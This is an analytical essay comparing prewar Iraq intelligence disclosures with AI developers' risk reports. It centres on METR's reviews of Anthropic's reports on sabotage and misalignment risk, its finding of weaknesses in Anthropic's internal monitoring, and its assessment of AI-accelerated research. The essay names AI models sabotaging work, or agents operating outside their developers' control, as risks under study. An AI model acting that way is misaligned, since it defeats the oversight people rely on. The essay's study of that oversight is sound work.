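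Some of the agencies dissented. Iraq had been trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's nuclear experts, thought the tubes were probably not for a nuclear programme, although it agreed that Iraq was reviving one. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought they were most likely for artillery rockets, and saw no "compelling case" for a full nuclear weapons effort. Both dissents appear in the National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), along with one from the Air Force, which doubted that Iraq was building a small drone mainly to spread chemical or biological agents.

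On 4 October the CIA's director, George Tenet, published an unclassified paper with almost the same list of key judgements. Priest (2004) pointed out in *Report Says CIA Distorted Iraq Data* that this paper was the public's only look at the intelligence before the war. The Senate committee later compared the two texts.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological programme | "We judge" that all its key parts are active | All its key parts are active |
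| Chemical stockpile | Probably 100 to 500 tons, but "little specific information" | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Aluminium tubes | Energy Department thinks they are probably not for the nuclear programme | "Some" specialists think they are probably for conventional weapons |
| Drone | Probably for biological attack, but the Air Force disagrees | "Most analysts" think it is probably for biological attack |
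| Biological attack on the US | Probable if Saddam Hussein feared for his regime's survival | Iraq could deliver agents "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

The official who oversaw the public paper said he had removed "we" for style, because nobody had decided whose name the paper would carry. That may be true, but a 1998 government paper on the same subject expressed doubt with phrases like "Iraq probably", which don't need a "we".

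Officials said they did not name the agencies that disagreed because, if Iraq learned that an American agency believed the tubes were for rockets, it would know that this was a credible cover story. The worry makes sense, but the paper had already disclosed that some American specialists believed this. Naming the Energy Department would have told Iraq little more, while showing American readers that the doubters included the people who knew most about centrifuges. The paper's use of "most" was also misleading, because the four agencies that analysed every kind of intelligence were evenly split on whether the tubes were for centrifuges. The majority came from adding two agencies that mainly collected signals and images.

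Members of Congress could read the classified estimate, but congressional aides told the *Washington Post* in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the summary. The summary included the main dissents, but its second sentence stated without qualification that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons". Anyone who read only the summary also missed the State Department's view, on page 84, that claims about Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were "highly dubious". Congress authorised the war a week after the public paper came out.

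### Powell's speech to the Security Council

On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the case for action against Iraq to the United Nations (UN). He had spent days with analysts removing weak material. His department's intelligence bureau had marked 38 items in a draft as weak or unsubstantiated, and the drafters cut or corrected 28 of them. Powell did not hear about some other weaknesses, so he could not remove them.

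Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, and described four sources. The main one was an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball. The only American official who had met him before the war was a Defense Department employee working at the CIA. The official recalled that Curveball had arrived with a terrible hangover, and knew that Curveball's handlers were still trying to confirm his identity. Nine months before the speech, the Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a "fabrication notice" warning about another of the four sources. An officer who knew about the notice sat through two meetings on the speech without realising that the speech relied on that source.

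The day before Powell's speech, the official who had met Curveball put his doubts in an email. A CIA manager replied that "this war's going to happen regardless" of what Curveball had said. The manager later explained that he had got this impression from the newspapers, and that his colleagues had already heard the objections many times. Powell had not heard them, and Tenet told the Senate committee that Powell should have.

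In the speech, Powell stated other claims more firmly than the intelligence reports had. He said that Iraqis had scraped away the ground at one site to hide traces of chemical weapons. The report on the satellite images had noted that scraping the ground is a common fire precaution at ammunition depots, though it could also hide evidence. The Senate committee concluded that much of what the CIA supplied or cleared for Powell was "overstated, misleading, or incorrect".

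### The British dossier

According to Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016, the British government was preparing a public paper in March 2002 on dangerous weapons in four countries. Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, commented that the paper had to show an "exceptional threat from Iraq" and did not quite do so yet. Officials then advised him that the evidence would not convince the public of an imminent threat, and the government postponed publication. Its silence that spring was therefore a sign of weak evidence, as Milgrom's sceptical buyer would have inferred.

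The government published a dossier on Iraq alone on 24 September. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes secret assessments for ministers, took responsibility for the text, and Tony Blair, the prime minister, called it "extensive, detailed and authoritative". It included a claim that Iraq could use some chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order, but did not make clear what kind of weapons these were. The US Senate committee described a foreign intelligence report from the same month that gave 45 minutes as the longest time Iraq needed to move munitions into place. Readers of the dossier could easily have imagined missiles aimed at cities rather than shells placed near guns for use against an invading army.

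Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reviewed the intelligence in 2004. His statement, in the Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004), cleared the government of deliberate distortion, but he found that the dossier had left out the intelligence committee's warnings about how little it knew. He also found that the committee should not have included the 45-minute claim in that form. According to BASIC (2018), he wrote in his report that the dossier's judgements went to, but not beyond, the "outer limits of the intelligence available".

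Salon (2004) gave examples of the warnings that did not reach the public. On 9 September the intelligence committee told ministers that making the nerve agents sarin and VX would depend heavily on hidden stocks of ingredients. It also admitted there was little evidence about where Iraq might make them.

The government also withheld evidence from some of its own experts. Brian Jones, who led a team of weapons analysts at the Ministry of Defence, objected to parts of the dossier. His superiors overruled him because of an intelligence report that they did not show his team. Like the public, the team had to accept that evidence they could not read answered their doubts. Butler concluded that Jones had been right to object and that the experts should have seen the report.

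Chilcot's inquiry found that the government had presented the threat "with a certainty that was not justified", according to European Sources Online's *The Iraq Inquiry*. The inquiry agreed with Butler that it was a mistake to combine an intelligence assessment with a case for action. It saw a fundamental difference between wording an assessment carefully, to avoid claiming more than the evidence supports, and arranging evidence to persuade.

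### Wrong evidence, overconfident analysis and exaggeration

Some of the evidence was wrong. Butler found that doubts arose after the war about a high proportion of the human sources behind the British assessments, including the chain that had produced the 45-minute claim. He also noted, in a passage that the Iraq Inquiry quoted, that British intelligence had no agents with first-hand knowledge of Iraq's weapons programmes, so most reports were inferences. Officials can accurately report evidence that is wrong. Powell told the Security Council that Saddam had authorised his commanders to use chemical weapons, and the Senate committee confirmed that intelligence reports had indicated this, but the invading forces found no significant stocks of these weapons.

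Analysts also drew stronger conclusions than their evidence supported. The Senate committee found that most of the estimate's major judgements either overstated the underlying reports or were not supported by them. When Iraq bought equipment with both civilian and military uses, analysts assumed the military use. They treated its use of front companies as a sign of guilt, although Iraq bought ordinary goods that way too. When they found little, they concluded that Iraq was hiding the rest, so gaps in the evidence made the threat look larger.

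A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb similarly concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgements about Iraq's weapons. It also found that the daily intelligence briefs for the president and other senior officials were more alarmist than the estimate, so even the people with the best access to the evidence were reading an exaggerated account of it.

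Finally, both governments told the public more than their secret texts supported. *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* (Crail, 2008) reports that the Senate committee compared officials' speeches with the intelligence of the time and found that it did not support several of their specific claims. People can exaggerate without lying. In 2004 the committee had found no evidence of political pressure on the analysts, and someone who deletes "we judge" to improve the style can mislead readers as badly as someone who deletes it to deceive them.

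These errors built on one another. The agencies based a confident judgement on the claims of an informant whose own handlers had doubts about him, and Powell then presented that judgement to the world as fact.

### What publicity would have caught

Public exaggeration would have been the easiest to catch, because the government only had to publish the key judgements with their caveats and dissents. The White House did so on 18 July 2003, four months after the invasion. The Parliament of Australia then reprinted them and underlined the words missing from the earlier paper. The CIA kept most of the rest secret. The copy it released in June 2004 had text on only 14 of its 93 pages, according to the National Security Archive (2004).

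By July 2003 Saddam had fallen, so publishing was less dangerous than it would have been in October 2002. But the words "we judge" would not have exposed an informant at any time. Admitting to "little specific information" about the chemical stockpile might have told Saddam that his secrets were safe. That was a real reason to withhold the admission, but the administration was asking Congress to authorise a war partly because of that stockpile.

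Publishing the whole estimate would have done less to correct the overconfident analysis, because the estimate was itself overconfident. To establish this, the Senate committee's staff read about 15,000 pages of assessments and source reports, received over 30,000 more pages, and interviewed more than 200 people. They tried to set aside what investigators had learned since the war, but this is hard, and some of the flaws were probably less obvious in 2002. Newspaper readers could not have repeated this work, and much of the material would have been unsafe to publish.

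By contrast, publishing the measurements of the tubes Iraq had ordered would have revealed little, because Iraq already knew them. Engineers anywhere could then have considered whether tubes 81 millimetres across with walls 3.3 millimetres thick were better suited to centrifuges or rockets. The Energy Department's experts had already examined that question, and publication would have brought them outside support.

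Publishing Curveball's reports would probably not have exposed him as unreliable. No government could have published his identity, and readers would not have known about the hangover or his handlers' doubts. Catching him required someone with access to the people who dealt with him and the authority to stop others from using his claims. The official who sent the email had the access but not the authority. For this kind of error, sharing more information among insiders would have helped more than disclosing it to the public.

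### Evidence the public already had

Defenders of the two governments can reply that the public did not really depend on secret evidence. Many countries suspected Iraq. The Security Council had demanded its disarmament since 1991 and unanimously backed tougher inspections in November 2002. UN inspectors returned that month and reported openly. They found no evidence of biological weapons work at a vaccine institute that the American estimate had listed as a suspected production site. Nuclear inspectors found that the tubes fitted Iraq's explanation that they were for rockets. On 10 March 2003, ten days before the war began, the chief weapons inspector, Hans Blix, reminded the British ambassador that he still had no clear evidence of any banned weapons.

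The agreement among governments was weaker evidence than it seemed. A country could doubt that Iraq had destroyed all its old weapons without believing that it was making new ones, and France, Germany and Russia wanted the inspections to continue. The agencies also shared sources. The Americans had relied heavily on UN inspectors until 1998, and German intelligence passed them Curveball's reports. Governments that trust the same informant can all make the same mistake, just as the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb all overlooked lithium-7's contribution to its yield.

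The inspectors' findings are a more serious challenge to the case for publicity, because they gave the public good contrary evidence before the war and didn't prevent the invasion. One reason is that the case for war rested on evidence that was weaker but secret, which made the findings easier to dismiss. When the inspectors contradicted the CIA about the tubes, its analysts suggested that Iraq was fooling the inspectors. Citizens had no way to know whether the CIA had seen something that the inspectors had not. Butler was surprised that British intelligence did not reassess its own sources as the inspections kept finding so little.

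The legality of the war depended on whether Iraq had broken its obligations. Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised Blair on 7 March that the inspectors' views on this would be "highly significant". A week later Goldsmith's office asked for confirmation that Iraq had broken its obligations. Blair's office replied that this was the prime minister's "unequivocal view" and did not mention the inspectors' views.

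It is also unclear how much the decision depended on the evidence. Butler found that no new intelligence had prompted the British government's shift towards stronger action in early 2002. If the government had other reasons, more accurate publications might not have changed its mind, though they could have changed Parliament's. Blair accepted that the dossier needed more caveats but, according to the Iraq Inquiry, doubted that publishing the intelligence assessment separately from the government's case would have made much difference to its reception. He may be right, because many people already believed that Iraq had the weapons.

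### Ukraine in 2022

Nineteen years later the same two governments again used intelligence publicly, this time to warn that Russia was planning a war. From November 2021 they described the Russian build-up around Ukraine and published satellite images of it. They also warned that Russia might install a puppet government in Kyiv and stage attacks to blame on Ukraine. Many people remembered Iraq and suspected another exaggeration, but Russia invaded on 24 February 2022.

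*Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* (Dylan and Maguire, 2022) describes how most of these disclosures gave conclusions, with very little of the underlying intelligence. When Ned Price, the State Department's spokesman, announced that Russia was considering using a fake video as a pretext for invasion, Matthew Lee of the Associated Press asked where the declassified information was. Price said he had just delivered it. Lee objected that Price had made only "a series of allegations".

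Lee was right, but Price had reasons for saying so little. In 1927 Stanley Baldwin, Britain's prime minister, justified breaking off relations with the Soviet Union by quoting decoded Soviet telegrams in Parliament. The Soviets promptly changed their codes, and for the next two decades British codebreakers could read far fewer of their most secret diplomatic messages. British intelligence told recruits this story to warn them about politicians.

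In 2022 the governments protected their sources by sharing some material, including raw reports, with allies but not the public. Outsiders could still check some of the governments' claims. Commercial satellites photographed the Russian forces, and people posted phone and dashcam videos of military convoys. Russia had brought field hospitals, bridging equipment and spare ammunition, which it would hardly have needed for a bluff. Independent analysts quickly exposed several Russian fabrications.

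The disclosures did not deter the invasion, but Dylan and Maguire think they made Russia's excuses for it less believable. They also say that exposing Vladimir Putin's plans may have made it harder for him to back down without losing face.

Governments had better evidence about Ukraine in 2022 than they had had about Iraq, and outsiders could see some of what it described. Greater openness does not explain why they were right about Ukraine, because Powell told the Security Council far more about his individual sources than Price told reporters. Governments also used the Ukraine evidence to issue a warning, which exposed people to much less danger than an invasion and so needed less justification.

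### Why some forecasts are easier to check

The warning about Ukraine also had a fairly short deadline. Suppose one analyst gives a 90 percent chance of invasion within a month, another gives 20 percent, and an outsider thinks the two figures are equally likely to be right. By Bayes' rule, the outsider's confidence in the first analyst should rise from 50 to about 82 percent if the invasion happens, and fall to about 11 percent if it doesn't. In practice, a month without an invasion would have been harder to interpret, because the governments could have said that their warning had deterred Putin.

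Suppose an AI developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 per year, and a critic puts it at 1 in 50. Both expect the next year to pass safely. If it does, an outsider who began with equal confidence in each should raise her confidence in the developer from 50 percent to only about 50.5 percent, and after ten safe years to about 55 percent. She would need about 78 safe years to learn as much about the developer and the critic as she could learn about the two analysts in a single month, even if the risk stayed the same while the technology changed. A catastrophe would be strong evidence for the critic's estimate, but it would come too late to help.

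Another reason the claims about Iraq were hard to refute is that an inspector who found nothing in one building could always be told that the weapons were in another. Only an occupying army could search thoroughly enough to settle the matter.

Some of a developer's judgements are much easier to check than its estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6, for example, covered only the next three months. Afterwards, the company could compare the answers with what the model had done and publish the result without revealing any research tasks. A good record on such forecasts would show that the staff understand their models, but not that they can judge how likely a rare disaster is.

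### What carries over to AI companies

The caveats and dissents missing from the papers on Iraq were among the safest parts of the secret texts to publish, and the same is probably true of AI risk reports. Knowing that a conclusion rests on one small test, or that two of the company's researchers disagreed with it, does not enable a rival to train a model or a terrorist to grow a virus. Since Butler's review, the first page of each Joint Intelligence Committee assessment has had a box describing the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence behind it, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*. A developer could add a similar box to its risk reports, stating which conclusions depend on unpublished evidence. Someone who has read both the published and unpublished versions could then confirm that the box was accurate, as METR could for Anthropic's reports.

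Chilcot's objection to mixing assessment with advocacy applies even more strongly to developers, because a developer that writes its own risk report uses the same document to assess the danger and to defend its wish to continue. The British government, by contrast, had a separate committee that normally made neutral assessments.

The error is likely to run in the opposite direction, though, because a developer that wants to continue has reason to understate the danger, whereas the governments that wanted to act against Iraq had reason to overstate it. In a risk report, the equivalent of deleting "we judge" would be writing that a model cannot do something when tests showed only that it had not done it yet. Groupthink could have a similar effect if staff who expect their model to be safe explain away results that suggest otherwise.

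States and companies also keep secrets from different people for different reasons. Saddam could have used a leaked detail to find an informant or move a factory, and the Americans would then have known less about him. A developer's competitors cannot stop it from testing its own models, and publishing a test score does not put anyone's life at risk. But competitors might copy the developer's methods. That may justify hiding how it trains a model, but it is a poor reason to hide how uncertain the developer is about the model's safety.

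A government that fears an attack may also have to act before anyone can check its evidence. A company faces pressure from competitors but not usually the threat of attack, so it has more time to let someone check. The Iraq war suggests that even governments overestimate how quickly they need to act. The Chilcot inquiry concluded that military action in March 2003 was not a last resort, and the weapons inspectors had to leave before finishing their work because the invasion was about to begin.

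## Whether a trusted reader can stand in for the public: METR's reviews at Anthropic

Readers of the CIA's public paper on Iraq had nobody to tell them which caveats had been removed. METR has filled that role for some of Anthropic's risk reports. Since October 2025, its staff have read passages that Anthropic cut, studied some of the data behind the company's claims, and published their own opinions. Anthropic has usually kept some control over what they may publish, so their reviews are a fair test of how far an inspector can stand in for people who never see the evidence.

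METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to METR's *Updates*, it began as part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, separated from it in 2023, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work. AI companies do give it free access to their models, which it uses for both evaluations and its own research. Although METR does not rely on Anthropic for money, it needs the company's consent to read its files.

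### Reviews from October 2025 to October 2026

In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. Anthropic had argued that this risk was "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and that the same would hold for later models within certain limits. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared drafts with and without the redactions. Comparing them is the surest way to find out whether a redaction hides something damaging, and ordinary readers could not do this.

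The next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR again received the full text, including five passages missing from the public version. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR gave its view of each removal and called the presentation of the evidence generally clear, though it wanted more analysis in places. Anthropic was still revising the report, so METR reviewed both the version of 11 February and one it received on 3 March, before the public had seen the changes. METR promised to publish an update if the final text differed in any way that affected its opinion. Without that promise, readers could not have been sure that METR had reviewed the version they were reading.

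In March METR also reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. Someone who only read risk reports would probably have missed them.

In May METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, which relied partly on the survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic had asked few people, and METR saw problems with how the questions were framed and how finely they distinguished between answers. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before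 it could do all of the work. By November METR believed something like this was happening.

An outsider could have made several of these criticisms, since the size of the survey and the outline of the argument were public. An outsider would have had more difficulty confirming the rating, as METR did. But METR's agreement left readers in an odd position, because METR considered the published argument inadequate and still accepted its conclusion, presumably on other grounds. METR (2026) noted that Anthropic had shown it some of the non-public evidence for other projects, and tried to mark where this had influenced its conclusions.

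Later in May METR published its report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which assessed the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might operate outside their control. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of the four had redacted anything important to its conclusions. A reader who trusts METR can therefore ignore most of the redactions, which a statement from the companies could not have made possible. But METR needed all four companies to agree to take part, and would need their agreement again for another such report. In November it acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

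Anthropic had considerable formal control over two of METR's later publications. METR (2026) drafted a summary of its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could then edit the draft, though METR approved the final text. METR had relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 standard tests, and had ten working days to run its own tests.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report using only Anthropic's internal version of it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

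Even an unused veto makes a set of reviews slightly weaker evidence. If a company blocked every damning review, the public would see only favourable ones and might think METR never found anything seriously wrong. Because Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed the veto, readers can at least allow for that possibility.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of 5 November went much further. Its purpose was to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on it at the company. They interviewed some 15 employees and studied internal figures on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic even showed them forecasts for a future model, according to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI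 is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.)

Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and had no access to them, so it relied on the company's records and its employees' accounts. This is perhaps closest to the moderate level of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, where auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

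Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The published part of the argument uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. For models that Anthropic had never released, METR used the date when most employees could start using them. METR found that scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

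The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but this accounted only for uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to such tests less than its competitors do.

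METR was able to publish a graph that included internal models, evidence the public would not otherwise have had. The graph makes it much less plausible that Claude Mythos brought a single jump with no lasting change of pace. As Mowshowitz points out, anyone who looked only at released models could still argue that it had.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One told METR that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

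If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI adds 0.8 times the old pace. If Anthropic is moving at 1.3 times its old pace, AI adds only 0.24 times the old pace, and if it is moving at three times, AI adds 1.6. Two people who both accept the 80 percent figure can therefore have estimates of AI's contribution that differ by more than a factor of six.

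METR did not think AI could yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although some researchers had seen "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### What METR could not publish

Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether the findings depended significantly on what was redacted. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny summarises that table. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes a further gap in METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up.

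| Question | What METR published | What Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster is progress? | Growth in test scores, with alternative calculations | Estimates of progress in algorithms; key intermediate measures |
| How much of this is due to AI? | A guess of about 80 percent | Reasons for the guess |
| Could progress speed up further? | No obvious bottleneck within a year | Details of bottlenecks; forecasts |

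Cotra works at METR, but she did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, so she read it much as the public did. She could still use the published conclusions to estimate how much more research labour a speed-up would require. She reasoned that if Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast without faster growth in computing power, its algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and computing power matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, she raised her estimate to about ten times.

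She noticed that this was close to the average estimate from Anthropic's staff, who said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence because people had voted with emoji reactions in a chat program.

Other people can check Cotra's steps and dispute her assumption that labour and computing power matter equally, but they cannot check her starting point, that progress is twice as fast. If it were only 1.3 times as fast, the same method would give a factor of two or three, rather than four to nine, before her adjustment for harder ideas. Whether 1.3 or 2 is the better figure depends partly on the redacted evidence.

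In her earlier essay on transparency, Cotra distinguished between trusting investigators' honesty and trusting their judgement. Readers of the November assessment have to trust both. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. The METR team was not unanimous. Another honest expert with the same access might have settled on 1.4. METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

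Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. That is a natural reading, but someone who doubts the finding could equally suppose that the redacted evidence is muddled. Neither can tell from the published text who is right.

The redactions should still arouse less suspicion than cuts of the same size in a report by Anthropic. When a company redacts its own report, readers may wonder whether the missing passages contradict its conclusion. METR read the evidence before reaching its conclusions, and could publish the main ones freely. Any redacted evidence that seriously undermined those conclusions should therefore have affected them, as long as METR understood it.

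### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's second publication of 5 November, a review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's August risk report, shows more clearly what a reader with access can do. METR had read both the public version of the report and a private one. According to the summary of the public version in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products, and AI was making the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

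The exact words, according to Brinsa, were "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

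The public sentence accurately summarised the central estimate, and it left out a caveat that favoured Anthropic, that the estimate was probably too high. But most people who read "not yet by a factor of 2" would picture something like 1.5, and would not guess that the company thought it might already have passed two. Leaving out that uncertainty made the danger look further off. The CIA's paper on Iraq had lost its caveats in much the same way, though the effect there was to make a danger look more certain.

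The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic attached consequences to the number. According to Cotra, the safety policy that Anthropic adopted in July sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic reaches it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in an early November filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has.

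METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but it thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold at the time.

None of the usual reasons for secrecy seems to apply to the missing caveat. Knowing that Anthropic is unsure whether its research has doubled in speed would not help a rival speed up its own. Anthropic could have redacted the private wording from METR's review but didn't, so it evidently didn't consider the wording very sensitive. It may simply have shortened the text carelessly. Whatever the reason, readers of the public report could not have discovered the omission themselves.

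METR was also slow to publish the correction, which appeared nearly 12 weeks after the public report. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in that time as it used to make in five and a half months. Brinsa argues that when models help build their successors, such delays become the period in which oversight "either happens or doesn't".

### What METR's access achieved

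METR corrected the impression left by the August report and exposed the weaknesses of the February survey. The correction required access to a secret text, so outside experts could not have made it from public information alone.

The review also provided a second opinion from a team that, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected to find substantial acceleration. Reviewers are more persuasive when they change their minds than when they confirm what they already believed. However, the finding may have been welcome to Anthropic, which was about to offer shares to the public, since investors may like to hear that the company's research has doubled in speed.

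METR accepted Anthropic's risk ratings in October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026. That agreement deserves a little less weight than METR's criticisms of the reasoning, because a careless reviewer would have agreed each time too. A reviewer that wanted to please Anthropic would have had no reason to publish those criticisms, so they are better evidence of METR's independence.

METR's most useful contribution may be its table of redacted evidence, which turned several deep secrets into shallow ones. Outsiders now know that Anthropic has estimates of its progress in algorithms and forecasts for future models, so they can ask to see both.

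METR disclosed its own difficulties too. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped one planned check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR had meant to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, which would have helped outsiders judge a company that says it puts safety first. METR could not insist on seeing the figures, but it could tell readers that the check had been dropped. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without the conflict had reviewed that person's work.

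In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with telling the public a good deal in August that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. His praise assumes that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it". METR's review offers some reassurance. METR found that the public version had omitted something significant about the pace of research, but still agreed that the risk was low.

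Anthropic can defend its conduct fairly well. It voluntarily gave METR access to some of its most valuable records, left METR in control of its methods and conclusions, and allowed METR to publish an embarrassing comparison with its own private report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A company that allowed no outside review would have had nothing to redact and would have attracted much less criticism for its secrecy. If Anthropic had expected to publish everything METR read, it would probably have shown METR less.

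This defence is stronger for redactions that conceal methods than for those that conceal judgements. An estimate of how much a particular algorithm improved a model could well help a rival, as Anthropic told Parliament. It is less clear why every reason for attributing 80 percent of the acceleration to AI would help one, and METR was not free to explain the difference.

### Parliament asks for the rest

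The British committee that wanted to read the missing evidence had been considering this problem for some time. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety, including a lack of statutory powers to access models and of independent verification of companies' safety claims.

Nine days later its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Pip White at Anthropic. He asked the company to provide METR's full assessment or explain each redaction by 4 December, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

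White (2026) refused on the last day. She gave the risk of helping other developers as the reason for all the redactions, without addressing them one by one. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, that the findings were serious, and that the committee was right to examine them. She described the harm to verification as part of "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess."

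Byrne (2026) replied the same day with his narrower request for a confidential copy. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He wrote that the committee "must have access to evidence that allows us to judge the risks". As of 5 December, his deadline of 11 December had not passed.

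Byrne's second request largely addresses White's stated reason for refusing. A confidential copy can't help other developers unless they get access to it, through a leak or some other way. Anthropic would need a different reason to refuse again, and it has a few. The committee has 11 members from three parties, as well as staff, so more people would know the secrets. Even METR, which routinely handles confidential material, had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Anthropic might also worry that other parliaments would ask for copies.

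The committee could meet most of these concerns by reading the document under supervision without keeping a copy, or by sending one adviser with the right expertise to read it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that already tests Anthropic's models, could also read it on the committee's behalf. In her letter, White praised Anthropic's work with the institute but did not offer to show the institute the missing evidence.

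MPs would probably be worse than METR at judging whether Anthropic's research has sped up by a factor of 1.4 or 2, but they might be quite good at judging whether a redaction protects a trade secret or spares the company embarrassment. Unlike METR, they are also answerable to some of the people exposed to the risk. Sagar's objection to secret oversight still applies, because voters could not tell whether the MPs had judged the evidence well. But the MPs could say publicly whether they agreed with METR, and a second reader whom Anthropic had not picked would make METR's account more credible.

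### Compulsory access

A Commons committee can formally call for documents, but it has little practical power over a company based in San Francisco. American authorities have more. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should ask for METR's full report and whatever else the company knows about the pace of its research.

Another route is a subpoena from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC can order a company to hand over documents or answer questions in writing, and can ask a court to enforce the order. The law generally forbids it to publish the trade secrets it obtains, so Anthropic could not object that competitors would see them. The FTC mainly polices unfair, deceptive or anticompetitive business practices rather than catastrophic risk, but it might well take an interest in a company whose public statements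 about safety are more reassuring than its private ones.

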